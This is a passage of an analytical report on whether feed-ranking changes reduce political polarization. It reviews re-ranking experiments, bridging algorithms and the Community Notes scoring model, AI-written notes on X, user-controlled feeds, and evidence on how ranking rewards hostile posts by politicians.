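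A smaller effect is plausible because Stray and colleagues' participants received a much weaker treatment. The study recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones. They were active on the three sites for an average of about eight and a half minutes a day. Piccardi and colleagues told their participants to use X only in the browser, and they had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day.

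Many people also dropped out. Of the roughly 17,000 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey in January 2025. The treatment and control groups completed surveys at almost the same rate, so dropout probably didn't create the difference between them. But the results describe unusually persistent participants, who may respond differently from everyone else.

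Dropout also weakens the claim that the effect is lasting. The published estimate combines a survey just before the November election with one in January, and about 60% of the answers came from the first. By then, the three rankings that add posts had been running for about four weeks on X and Reddit and for one or two on Facebook. Stray and colleagues believe they measured a stable effect because users usually adapt to a new ranking within about three months. Separate estimates for November and January would show whether the effect lasted.

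It isn't clear which platform was responsible either. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, the estimated fall was 0.015 SD and not significant. That group is about half the sample, which is too few people to reliably detect an effect that small. When the researchers left out only the heavier users of X, the estimate stayed at 0.027 SD.

Both teams describe their results in years of rising polarization. Piccardi and colleagues equate their shifts with about three years of change in the United States. Stray and colleagues put the annual rise in the party gap at 0.6 degrees, so a change of 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of that rise. At that rate, the gap would grow by 24 degrees over four decades, and the new rankings would reverse about 6% of that. The comparison doesn't imply that feeds caused the rise, most of which came before ranked feeds existed.

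Other ways of reducing polarization have had larger effects. *Why depolarization is hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025), a review cited by Stray and colleagues, found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees across many interventions. Most were one-off exercises, and the review raised serious doubts about whether their effects last and whether they could reach whole populations. A platform could apply a new ranking to all its users at once and leave it running. If the 1.5-degree improvement from re-ranking lasts, it might therefore be worth more than a larger one that fades.

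The result hardly conflicts with the null results on Meta's platforms. An effect of 0.027 SD is close to the smallest that even those large experiments could have detected, and none of them specifically targeted hostile content.

### What it costs in time and satisfaction

Companies that sell advertising have little reason to adopt a ranking that drives people away. In an earlier trial, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used an extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People saw fewer advertisements and spent less time on the platforms. Daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025).

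Piccardi and colleagues' preprint reported no significant effect on engagement, but in the published version some measures fell. ScienceBlog reports that participants shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts overall, although they reacted to a slightly larger share of what they saw.

In Stray and colleagues' study, participants spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes more a day on X, an increase of about 11%. They conclude that a platform's existing ranking does not necessarily maximize engagement, so a less polarizing one might not reduce it. Their paper's title describes the result as less polarization "without sacrificing engagement".

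The reported rise in time on X probably describes the two reordering rankings instead of all five. The pooled figures for time are almost identical to the figures for those two alone, while a simple average of all five estimates for X gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes. The likely reason is that the statistical model compares people at the same stage of the study on the same date, and the control group's treatment period nominally began in September, together with the reordering rankings and a month before the other three. One of those three, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X by half a minute.

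Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic has the best record of the five. It reduced polarization, left user experience about the same and hardly changed total time across the three sites. But the sites belong to different companies, and X would have gained almost half a minute per user a day while Meta would have lost more than a third of a minute on Facebook. X has since rebuilt its ranking, so that gain may no longer be available.

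The opposite results for time on X are hard to reconcile. Piccardi and colleagues only moved hostile posts down, whereas the rankings that reordered posts also moved compassionate and curious ones up, which people may have preferred to read. The extension in the larger study also measured only desktop use, so it would have missed any drop in time spent on X on phones.

Participants in the larger study also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, on an index that covers meaningful connections, useful information, upsetting events and content they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of this decline. Add News had the largest fall in satisfaction as well as the largest fall in polarization. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that posts from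 strangers may have displaced posts people valued.

### If a whole platform changed its ranking

Stray and colleagues expect a ranking to have a larger effect if a platform adopts it for everyone. It would reach phones as well as desktop browsers. Users who became less hostile would like and share fewer hostile posts, which would improve other people's feeds. Politicians, journalists and other prominent users would also have a reason to write more constructively. Clementson (2026) likewise argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking gradually changes what people write.

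No trial has tested this. Both studies changed the feeds of only scattered individuals, as did the experiments that switched ranking off or on. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, an eight-week trial with 2,000 partisans on the social network Bluesky, did the same.

When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from participants, the platforms kept sending them as much toxic content as the control group received, ProMarket reports. This is some evidence against a quick improvement through users' own reactions, because participants could not react to the hidden posts and a system that learns from reactions might have started sending fewer of them. Six weeks may have been too short, or the platforms may have relied on older behaviour and on the reactions of similar users.

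Creators might also adapt to the scoring without becoming more constructive. Stray and colleagues had also planned to reward nuance, but dropped the nuance classifier because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used it for everyone, people who wanted a larger audience could have just written longer posts.

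## Designs that reward agreement or give users control

A company that wants a less divisive feed can reward posts that people in both camps approve of, or let users choose which kinds of posts rank higher in their feeds. Neither approach requires the company to decide which posts count as hostile.

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue for bridging-based ranking, which is designed to increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides" while leaving room for productive conflict. They see diverse approval (positive reactions from people who usually disagree) as a particularly promising signal for such a ranking.

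Suppose a platform has two camps of equal size, left and right. A post mocking a right-wing politician pleases 60% of the left and nobody on the right, while a post about a flood rescue pleases 25% of each camp. The mocking post is more popular overall (30% to 25%), and engagement-based ranking would put it at the top of left-wing feeds. A ranking that scores each post by the lower of the two camps' approval rates would put the rescue post first, with 25% against 0% for the mocking post.

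Bridging differs from showing people more posts from the other side, which could mean showing the mocking post to people on the right. Bail and colleagues tested such exposure in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), which Ovadya and Thorburn cite as a warning. Bail's team paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that retweeted politicians, commentators and media from the opposing side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

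Bail and colleagues found an increase in ideological polarization, whereas Levy's experiment with news subscriptions slightly reduced affective polarization. Both results can hold, since someone can think better of opponents while disagreeing with them more. The studies also used different sources, and a politician's tweets may provoke opponents more than a newspaper's reports do.

A weakness of diverse approval is that puppy videos do well on it without improving political discussion. When Stray and colleagues tested a feed based on predicted diverse approval, affective polarization did not change significantly.

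### How Community Notes scores a correction

The best-known bridging system ranks corrections instead of posts. In Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its ratings pass a test, which Twitter employees described in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). An earlier test required 84% of ratings to be helpful, which a large camp could reach without any support from the other side.

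The newer test uses matrix factorization with a single hidden trait. It predicts each rating, which is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as

rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model infers raters' viewpoints from patterns of agreement in their past ratings, without anyone labeling them as left or right. An ordinary recommender would use the whole formula to find the notes each person will like. Community Notes uses it to separate the support a note gets from like-minded raters from its support across viewpoints, and judges the note's quality only by the latter.

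Take an overall mean of 0.5, raters with a leniency of 0, and two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Found helpful in the +1 camp | 96 of 96 raters | 95% |
| Found helpful in the −1 camp | 0 of 4 raters | 95% |
| Average rating | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note's quality | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula has to give 0.5 + quality + viewpoint = 1 in the first camp and 0.5 + quality − viewpoint = 0 in the second. The only solution is a quality of 0 and a viewpoint of 0.5. Both camps rate note B the same, so its viewpoint is 0 and its quality is 0.45. Note A has the higher average vote, but X shows only note B.

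In 2022 a note needed a quality of at least 0.40 to be displayed. X later added a small buffer, so a note already on display was removed only if its quality fell below 0.39. The company keeps revising its rules, so the current threshold may differ. In this example, a threshold of 0.40 means the two camps' approval rates must average at least 90%.

The example leaves out shrinkage, a penalty on large values that limits how far a few ratings can move the model's estimates. The penalty is five times as heavy for quality as for viewpoint, so the model attributes support to viewpoint whenever viewpoint can explain the ratings. If only the +1 camp has rated a note, and everyone in it found the note helpful, any quality and viewpoint that add up to 0.5 would fit those ratings. The penalty is smallest when the viewpoint is five times the quality, which gives a quality of about 0.08. The note therefore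 stays hidden until people from the other camp support it too.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The figure was 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. In a second survey, in April 2022, the reduction was about 26% and did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Twitter also showed notes to randomly chosen users during normal use, and these users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts with notes.

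### Few notes appear, and many disappear

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, analysed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10.0% of them to the public, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared, so about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed.

The rate seems to have changed little. In June 2026, 10.4% of notes written by people succeeded, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). That figure excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so the share of all human-written notes that succeeded was lower.

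Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. Chuai and colleagues found that ratings surged once a note appeared, with people who shared the writer's views becoming more supportive and people with opposing views becoming more negative. Notes disappeared more often from posts about politics or health and from posts by influential users. The researchers estimate that negative ratings from people with opposing views contributed substantially to these disappearances. Some notes would have disappeared anyway, because a note that passes the threshold on a few lucky early ratings tends to fall back below it as more arrive.

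Notes also arrive late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% of the widely seen false claims ISD sampled received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews four years of research on Community Notes. It cites an estimate by Renault and colleagues that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time its note appears, and that the note then cuts reposts by nearly half. If later views also fell by half, the note would reduce the post's total audience by only about 10%. In July 2026, X was working on alerts for people who had liked, replied to or reposted a post before its note appeared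 (Mehrotra, 2026, *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*). Such alerts could correct some of the early audience's beliefs, but they could not undo the post's spread.

A note that both camps approve of can still make replies angrier. The review cites a study in which anger in replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0% after a note appeared, with larger effects on political posts. This may be anger at the author for misleading readers rather than dislike of the author's party. But the finding is a reason not to assume that rewarding agreement reduces affective polarization.

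### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own staff run AI systems that propose notes, while people still rate them. Miller and colleagues at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, built the most productive of these systems, the Community Writer. It drafts notes with two versions of the language model Grok, filters out weak drafts, and deletes notes whose early ratings suggest they will fail. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed, while using only 22% of all ratings. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, AI wrote all the proposed notes.

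The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the first year. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human work, but based on their figures, AI seems to have replaced some of it. If the Community Writer's share was the same in September as in June, all other writers together produced 48% of 1.86 times the old total, or about 89% of the old total. Contributors may have written less because a good AI note was already there, or for other reasons.

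*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), an independent test, found that 13.07% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human notes. The AI still did better than 84.7% of individual human writers, which means that a skilled minority wrote a large part of the successful human notes. The AI also submitted its notes later than people did, so its notes collected fewer ratings, which probably lowered its score.

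X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit according to its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers average about 1.4% by the same formula. The limit discourages spam, but it also rewards AI writers for avoiding divisive posts, on which even an accurate note is likely to fail. The Community Writer uses a model to predict which posts will end up with a successful note and works on those first.

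X's own role in Community Notes has grown too. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program, and that X's owner frequently amplifies conspiracy theories about elections. The Community Writer has to follow the same quotas as outside systems, its code is public, and contributors can reject its notes. But contributors can only judge notes that someone has proposed, and X now chooses the topics of a large share of them. Since February 2026, X has also offered Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors refine with ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

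### Meta's version

Meta has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and now relies on community notes there. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Meta is also testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, where it plans to phase out professional fact-checking if the tests go well.

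Meta publishes an average of 240 Community Notes a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from the month before the November midterm elections and found that about a quarter concerned American politics. Many notes added unnecessary context or opinions rather than checking facts. Some corrected elected officials, whose false posts Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag.

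Community Notes on Meta's platforms seem to cover few false posts. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes appeared on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Outsiders will struggle to find out why, because Meta publishes only a small selection of recent notes, while X releases its notes and ratings in bulk.

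### What agreement leaves out

Opposing camps can share a mistake, so their agreement is not evidence of truth. In practice, displayed notes on X have often been accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. Contributors also rely on professional fact-checkers, citing their work in about one note in twenty, so notes might become less reliable if platforms stop paying for fact-checking.

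The more common failure is that an accurate note never appears. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 presidential election. They also cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that accurate notes on more polarizing subjects were less likely to succeed. Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that, in an extreme case, the system might work well only on trivial topics. If one camp's supporters reject every correction of their leaders, those leaders' false claims will go uncorrected, however good the notes are.

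Bridging also protects only the groups that the model can distinguish. In the worked example, suppose a tenth of each camp belongs to a religious minority whose members all find a note insulting, while everyone else finds it helpful. Then 90% of each camp approves of the note, its quality is 0.40, and X displays it. Ovadya and Thorburn raise the same problem for bridging in general, since a prejudice shared by left and right can bridge them.

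Small groups of raters can also block a note. Suppose 96 raters from one camp and 4 from the other all find a note helpful, which gives it a quality of 0.5. If one of the four changes their vote, approval in that camp falls to 75% and quality falls to 0.375, which is below the threshold, so the note is removed. Truong and colleagues, whom Mohammadi and colleagues cite, ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets and also found that a small fraction of biased raters could suppress helpful notes.

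People have tried to exploit this. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel owner who asked his more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of his posts as unhelpful. The note had reached helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, since many notes disappear without one.

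Community Notes has some protection against such campaigns. The 2022 version ignored raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for writers removed roughly half of all raters. But the filter can't distinguish saboteurs from people who honestly and correctly disagree with the majority, and it gives contributors an incentive to vote for whichever verdict they expect to win.

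### Feeds that users set for themselves

If users choose their own ranking, nobody else has to decide for them what counts as a good post. On Bluesky, users can subscribe to feeds built by other people or make their own with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze. On Mastodon, they can pick a server whose rules they like.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave users more detailed control. A language model labelled posts for the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues also used, and users set a weight for each. A post scored higher the more it expressed values the user had weighted positively. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the researchers showed participants their own X posts in two orders and asked which order reflected their chosen values.

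Participants could tell the new rankings from X's, but less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. The new rankings were almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06. This means that the two rankings agreed on the order of about 53% of pairs of posts, when chance would give 50%. The experiments show that people can steer a feed by their values, but they did not measure whether this changes attitudes to political opponents.

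*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 102 Americans in late 2021. All of them rated political news articles up or down, and a recommender learned from the ratings. Half also saw what the system had inferred about their interests and political leanings on eleven topics, and could correct it with sliders. The recommender scored each article on how well it matched the person's past ratings and how well it matched the slider settings, then combined the two scores.

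The sliders made people whose first recommendations were very partisan more likely to move to milder articles. They also made people who began with milder articles somewhat more likely to move towards the extremes. Both groups ended up with less politically varied news.

A feed can become more moderate and less varied at the same time. Suppose a feed has five articles at each end of the study's scale, which runs from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). If the user moves every slider to the centre, all ten articles may score 0. The sliders did make participants more aware that their recommendations were one-sided. However, with about 50 people in each group, the study was too small for precise estimates for people with different starting points.

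User controls also help only the people who use them. Most of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited were on the default ranked feed, although they could switch to the chronological one with a tap. If a quarter of a platform's users chose a feed that narrowed their party gap by 1.5 degrees, the effect in Stray and colleagues' trial, the average gap across the platform would shrink by less than 0.4 degrees. The effect could be even smaller if most of the people who chose that feed already disliked hostility.

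A recommender that keeps learning can also undo what a control or a campaign was meant to achieve. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. The recommender had learned from the clips that many users liked celebrity content, and it served them more of it. Similarly, if a platform inserted conciliatory political posts into people's feeds, an engagement-based recommender might learn only that they react to politics.

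### Who decides that a feed should reduce division

Existing rankings also influence how people treat each other, and their designers seldom ask users for permission. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that engagement-based ranking rarely receives the scrutiny given to proposals to replace it. This weakens the objection that bridging is uniquely manipulative, but it doesn't settle who should set the new goal. A company that deliberately changes how citizens feel about each other takes on a political role, even if most people would welcome the result.

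Critics also worry that bridging could mute legitimate conflict. Suppose 90% of one camp and 20% of the other support a campaign to give a disenfranchised minority the vote. Ranking posts by the lower of the two camps' approval rates would place the campaign's posts below a recipe that 25% of each camp likes. The people who benefit from the existing rules would in effect have a veto over how far the demand spreads. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge arguments that even destructive conflict can drive social change, and that some groups' views are too abhorrent to deserve bridging, but they insist that bridging should improve conflict, not remove it.

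How much conflict a design suppresses depends on what it rewards. A ranking that demotes insults and threats, as Piccardi and colleagues' did in part, still lets people demand the vote if they do so without abuse. Ranking by diverse approval also demotes a polite demand if the other camp dislikes it. Rules about tone can hold back serious grievances too, because the people who have them are often angry. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which members of minority groups said platforms had mistaken their posts about racism for hate speech. A narrow system such as Community Notes carries less of this risk, since an unpopular post stays in the feed whether or not it gets a note.

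Even people who agree on the goal have to choose how to measure it. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a large study in which one intervention reduced dislike of the other party but increased support for partisan violence. A platform that tracked only how warmly people rated the other party would have adopted it. They suggest leaving such choices to citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the people affected deliberates with facilitators. They also warn that a company or government that can measure which posts bring opposing groups together could use the same measurements to drive them apart.

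## From polarized feeds to harm in society

Supporters of less polarizing feeds usually assume that hostility between political camps damages democracy or leads to violence. Stray and colleagues give this as a reason for testing new rankings, but acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars have found limited evidence for the assumption. Their rankings slightly reduced affective polarization without changing support for partisan violence. If people's feelings about opponents have little effect on what they do or tolerate, a ranking that slightly improves those feelings may do very little to protect democracy or prevent violence.

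### Whether dislike weakens support for democratic rules

Democratic norms are rules that both camps have to respect even when the rules work against them, such as accepting an election result. In a 2020 draft, *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Support for Democratic Norms?*, Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues concluded that polarization "does not necessarily undermine support for norms", because the relationship depends on a person's party.

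In the version they published in 2021, they drew a more pessimistic conclusion from that pattern. In 2019, under a Republican president, Republicans who strongly disliked Democrats tended to oppose constitutional protections, while Democrats who strongly disliked Republicans tended to support them. In 2012, under a Democratic president, the pattern was reversed. These differences can cancel out in a national average, but they still matter because a president who wants to break a rule has the most to fear from his own supporters' objections.

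Surveys like these can't show that dislike causes the disregard for norms. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, therefore changed people's feelings experimentally, in five survey experiments with 12,341 participants. Four used a trust game, in which one player receives money and decides how much of it to send to a second player. The researchers triple that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Every participant was the second player and believed the first supported the other party. Over three rounds, some participants had only generous partners, while others received nothing.

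The generous partners warmed participants' feelings toward the other party by about as much as Americans' feelings had cooled over three decades. Participants also became less uneasy about dealing with that party's supporters. But their support for democratic norms and their estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths did not change. When they saw how their own member of Congress had voted, participants with warmer feelings judged the votes much as those with colder feelings did. In case these results were peculiar to the game, the fifth survey replaced it with corrections of false beliefs about the other party and an exercise in remembering a friend who supported that party.

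Broockman and colleagues measured these outcomes immediately, and they mostly succeeded in reducing dislike rather than increasing it. Someone whose dislike has grown over thirty years may also have changed friends, news sources and party loyalty, and a short game wouldn't undo those changes. The experiments are strong evidence that reducing dislike does not quickly repair people's commitment to norms, but weaker evidence that decades of growing hostility did no damage.

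Researchers also disagree about how to measure hostility. *Partisan Antipathy and the Erosion of Democratic Norms*, a working paper from Northwestern University, attributes the null results to how researchers usually define and measure antipathy. Using a different measure, it finds that antipathy does undermine support for fair play. If so, the trials of new rankings may have a similar problem, since they also rely largely on feeling thermometers. Vanagt, in *From Partisan Hearts to Cynical Minds*, proposes instead that affective polarization is a symptom of other factors, which themselves affect support for democracy and may push it in opposite directions.

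Most of this research is American, and results look different elsewhere. In an experiment in nine democracies, summarized by the University of Bergen in 2026, researchers told a third of the participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common and asked them to list at least three similarities. In six countries, this warmed feelings towards the least-liked party's supporters by roughly 3 to 10 degrees. Across all nine countries, participants became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of opponents' right to take part in elections.

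Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that "too much polarization is dangerous". The results only partly support this. Approval of aggression against opponents did not change, and in Italy several attitudes became less democratic. In the United States, the exercise had little effect on feelings and no clear effect on anything else. The re-ranking trials by Piccardi's and Stray's teams were also run in the United States, where warmer feelings seem to strengthen democratic norms least. A similar ranking might have more effect in Britain or Poland, where the exercise worked best, but researchers would have to test it there.

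### Polarization in twelve countries

If social media were a major cause of affective polarization, one might expect polarization to have risen wherever people went online. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, using 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated how much more people liked their own party than the others. In the United States, this gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020.

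| Change in points per decade | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
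| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period, polarization fell in half of the countries even though internet use grew in all of them. Countries where internet use or online news grew faster did not polarize faster. Rising polarization was most strongly associated with growing polarization among politicians and a growing nonwhite share of the population. In an earlier draft covering nine countries, Boxell and colleagues wrote that causes more distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news and growing racial divisions, fitted the findings better than universal causes. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, cited that draft in March 2021 when defending the company's ranking.

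The last two columns are less reassuring for Facebook. After 2000 the trend was upward in ten of the twelve countries, and it was higher than before 2000 in every country except Switzerland, so something may have changed in most of these democracies at once. However, several of the later estimates rest on only three to five surveys, and only the United States and Sweden show a statistically significant change when each country is taken individually. Splitting the data at 2000 also cannot isolate the effect of social media, since Facebook did not open to the general public until 2006.

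A comparison of countries could easily miss a real effect. If ranked feeds added 3 points per decade everywhere, while national politics added anything from −6 to +6, polarization would still fall in some countries. The growth of internet use would not predict which ones, because feeds would add the same amount in every country. Boxell and colleagues also caution that twelve countries are too few for firm conclusions about causes. Their data make it hard to argue that social media is enough to polarize a country, or that American polarization began with it, but social media may still have added to a rise that had other causes.

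### What ranking teaches people to post

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The Wall Street Journal described internal documents about the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). The new formula gave a like 1 point, a reshare without comment 5, and a significant comment 30. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported internally that European political parties had complained about the effects. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new ranking.

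The team estimated that figure rather than counting posts, and parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their attacks. Still, the team was describing its own behaviour to a company that could have checked the posts. Facebook replied to the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But the parties' claim in the document was narrower. They said that the ranking changed what they posted, which could be true even if polarization had begun long before.

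Clementson proposes that researchers treat engagement ranking as a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn which ones spread, so the supply of posts changes for everyone, including readers whom no post has persuaded. Munger, a political scientist, argued similarly in a comment on Meta's 2020 experiments that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. The models of adapting creators described earlier assume that producers respond to feedback in this way. In practice, this mechanism works only if hostile posts earn more attention than others and the people who write them respond to that reward.

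There is strong evidence that hostile posts get more attention. The University of Cambridge's *Slamming political rivals may be the most effective way to go viral* describes an analysis of more than 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Posts about the opposing side received about twice as many shares as posts about the author's own side. Each additional word referring to opponents raised the odds of a share by 67% on average, so two such words would nearly triple them.

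The people who provide this reward are not typical of the public. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that tweets dismissing opponents received more likes and retweets than tweets engaging with them constructively. A broader sample of Americans, if anything, preferred the constructive tweets, so a senator who judged public taste by retweets would be misled.

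Readers might reward attacks in a chronological feed too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of ranking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) comes closer by comparing accounts' visibility in Twitter's chronological and ranked feeds before the site became X. Many of the accounts that gained the most visibility from ranking seem to have belonged to provocateurs and influencers. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure among Democrats, Republicans and independents. A newcomer looking for accounts to imitate would have found the provocateurs more easily in the ranked feed.

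Some evidence suggests that politicians also respond to how well their posts do. According to Stanford HAI, the sociologist Robb Willer and the psychologist Johannes Eichstaedt found that American politicians became less civil on Twitter over a decade. Their analyses suggest that part of the rise in incivility came from learning, because politicians wrote more uncivil tweets after uncivil ones had done well. This evidence is observational, so heated disputes could have led to both more retweets and more incivility.

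### How much angrier politics has become

The broadest recent evidence comes from *The Rise of Anger* (2026), a Harvard working paper by Eva Davoine, Stefanie Stantcheva, Thomas Renault and Yann Algan. It covers tweets by members of Congress and by voters whom the researchers matched to electoral registers, which removes most doubts about bots. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of sentences expressing anger rose by 72% in the politicians' tweets and by 35% in the voters' tweets on policy. These are relative increases, so a rise from 20% to 27% of sentences would be a 35% increase. Angry tweets by either group received around 60% more retweets than tweets with no emotion. Anger is also the dominant emotion, and the Financial Times (2026), describing an earlier draft, notes that fear, disgust, hope and joy barely appear.

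The size of the increase among citizens depends heavily on the data and methods. Social Media Today, citing an earlier version, reported that the angry share of citizens' posts on policy had risen from 20% to 50%, an increase of 150%. The newer figure, for registered voters, is an increase less than a quarter as large.

The same study gives reasons to doubt that ranking is the main cause. Anger has also risen sharply in speeches on the floor of Congress, which no algorithm ranks, and is at its highest level in a century and a half. Some politicians may now speak with social media clips in mind, but other changes in congressional debate predate social media. *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches reveals a shift* (2024), which covers speeches from 1879 to 2022, finds that evidence-based language has declined since the mid-1970s. In the earlier version of the Harvard study, anger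 on Twitter began to rise steeply after the 2016 presidential election. Twitter introduced ranking that same year, so the effect of the new feed is hard to separate from that of Donald Trump's victory.

*Emotions and Policy Views*, an earlier abstract of the study by Algan, Stantcheva and colleagues (2025), reports that politicians' anger follows changes in political power, whereas citizens' anger has not fallen back. A constant reward for angry posts can't by itself explain why politicians calm down when their party wins, but it could make each angry period more intense.

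Changes of power may also help explain why studies disagree about which party is worse. *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on anger in tweets. *Entrepreneurs of conflict* (2026), a study in PNAS Nexus, instead looks at personal attacks and finds that Republicans are more likely to make a habit of them, although only a small minority in either party does. Both findings can be true, because an angry tweet about a cut to health care is not a personal attack.

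*Entrepreneurs of conflict* also finds that personal attacks bring politicians more media coverage, but that the extra coverage is not associated with more donations, larger election victories, more legislation or greater personal wealth. Researchers quoted by PsyPost suggest that visibility on social media can lead to media attention and potentially to votes, but the study finds only the media attention. For some legislators, attention may be the goal. Motte describes a market in which politicians compete for scarce visibility, and argues that engagement-based ranking strengthens the competition. A politician might then attack opponents just to avoid losing visibility to colleagues who do, even if the attacks win none of them extra votes.

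### Why experiments on individual users miss this

The feed experiments described earlier miss any effect of ranking on writers, because the treatment and control groups read the same writers. A hypothetical example shows how much of ranking's effect such experiments can miss.

| | Hostile share of what people write | Hostile share of what a user sees |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking for anyone, after writers have adapted | 5% | 5% |
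| Ranking for everyone | 8% | 12% |
| Ranking for everyone except one user | 8% | 8% |

Moving one user to a chronological feed lowers that user's exposure to hostile posts from 12% to 8%. Ending ranking for everyone would eventually lower it to 5%. The experiment therefore measures only 4 of the 7 percentage points by which ranking raises exposure. If ranking led writers to be hostile but did not favour hostile posts in any particular feed, the experiment would show no effect, although exposure would still be 8% instead of 5%.

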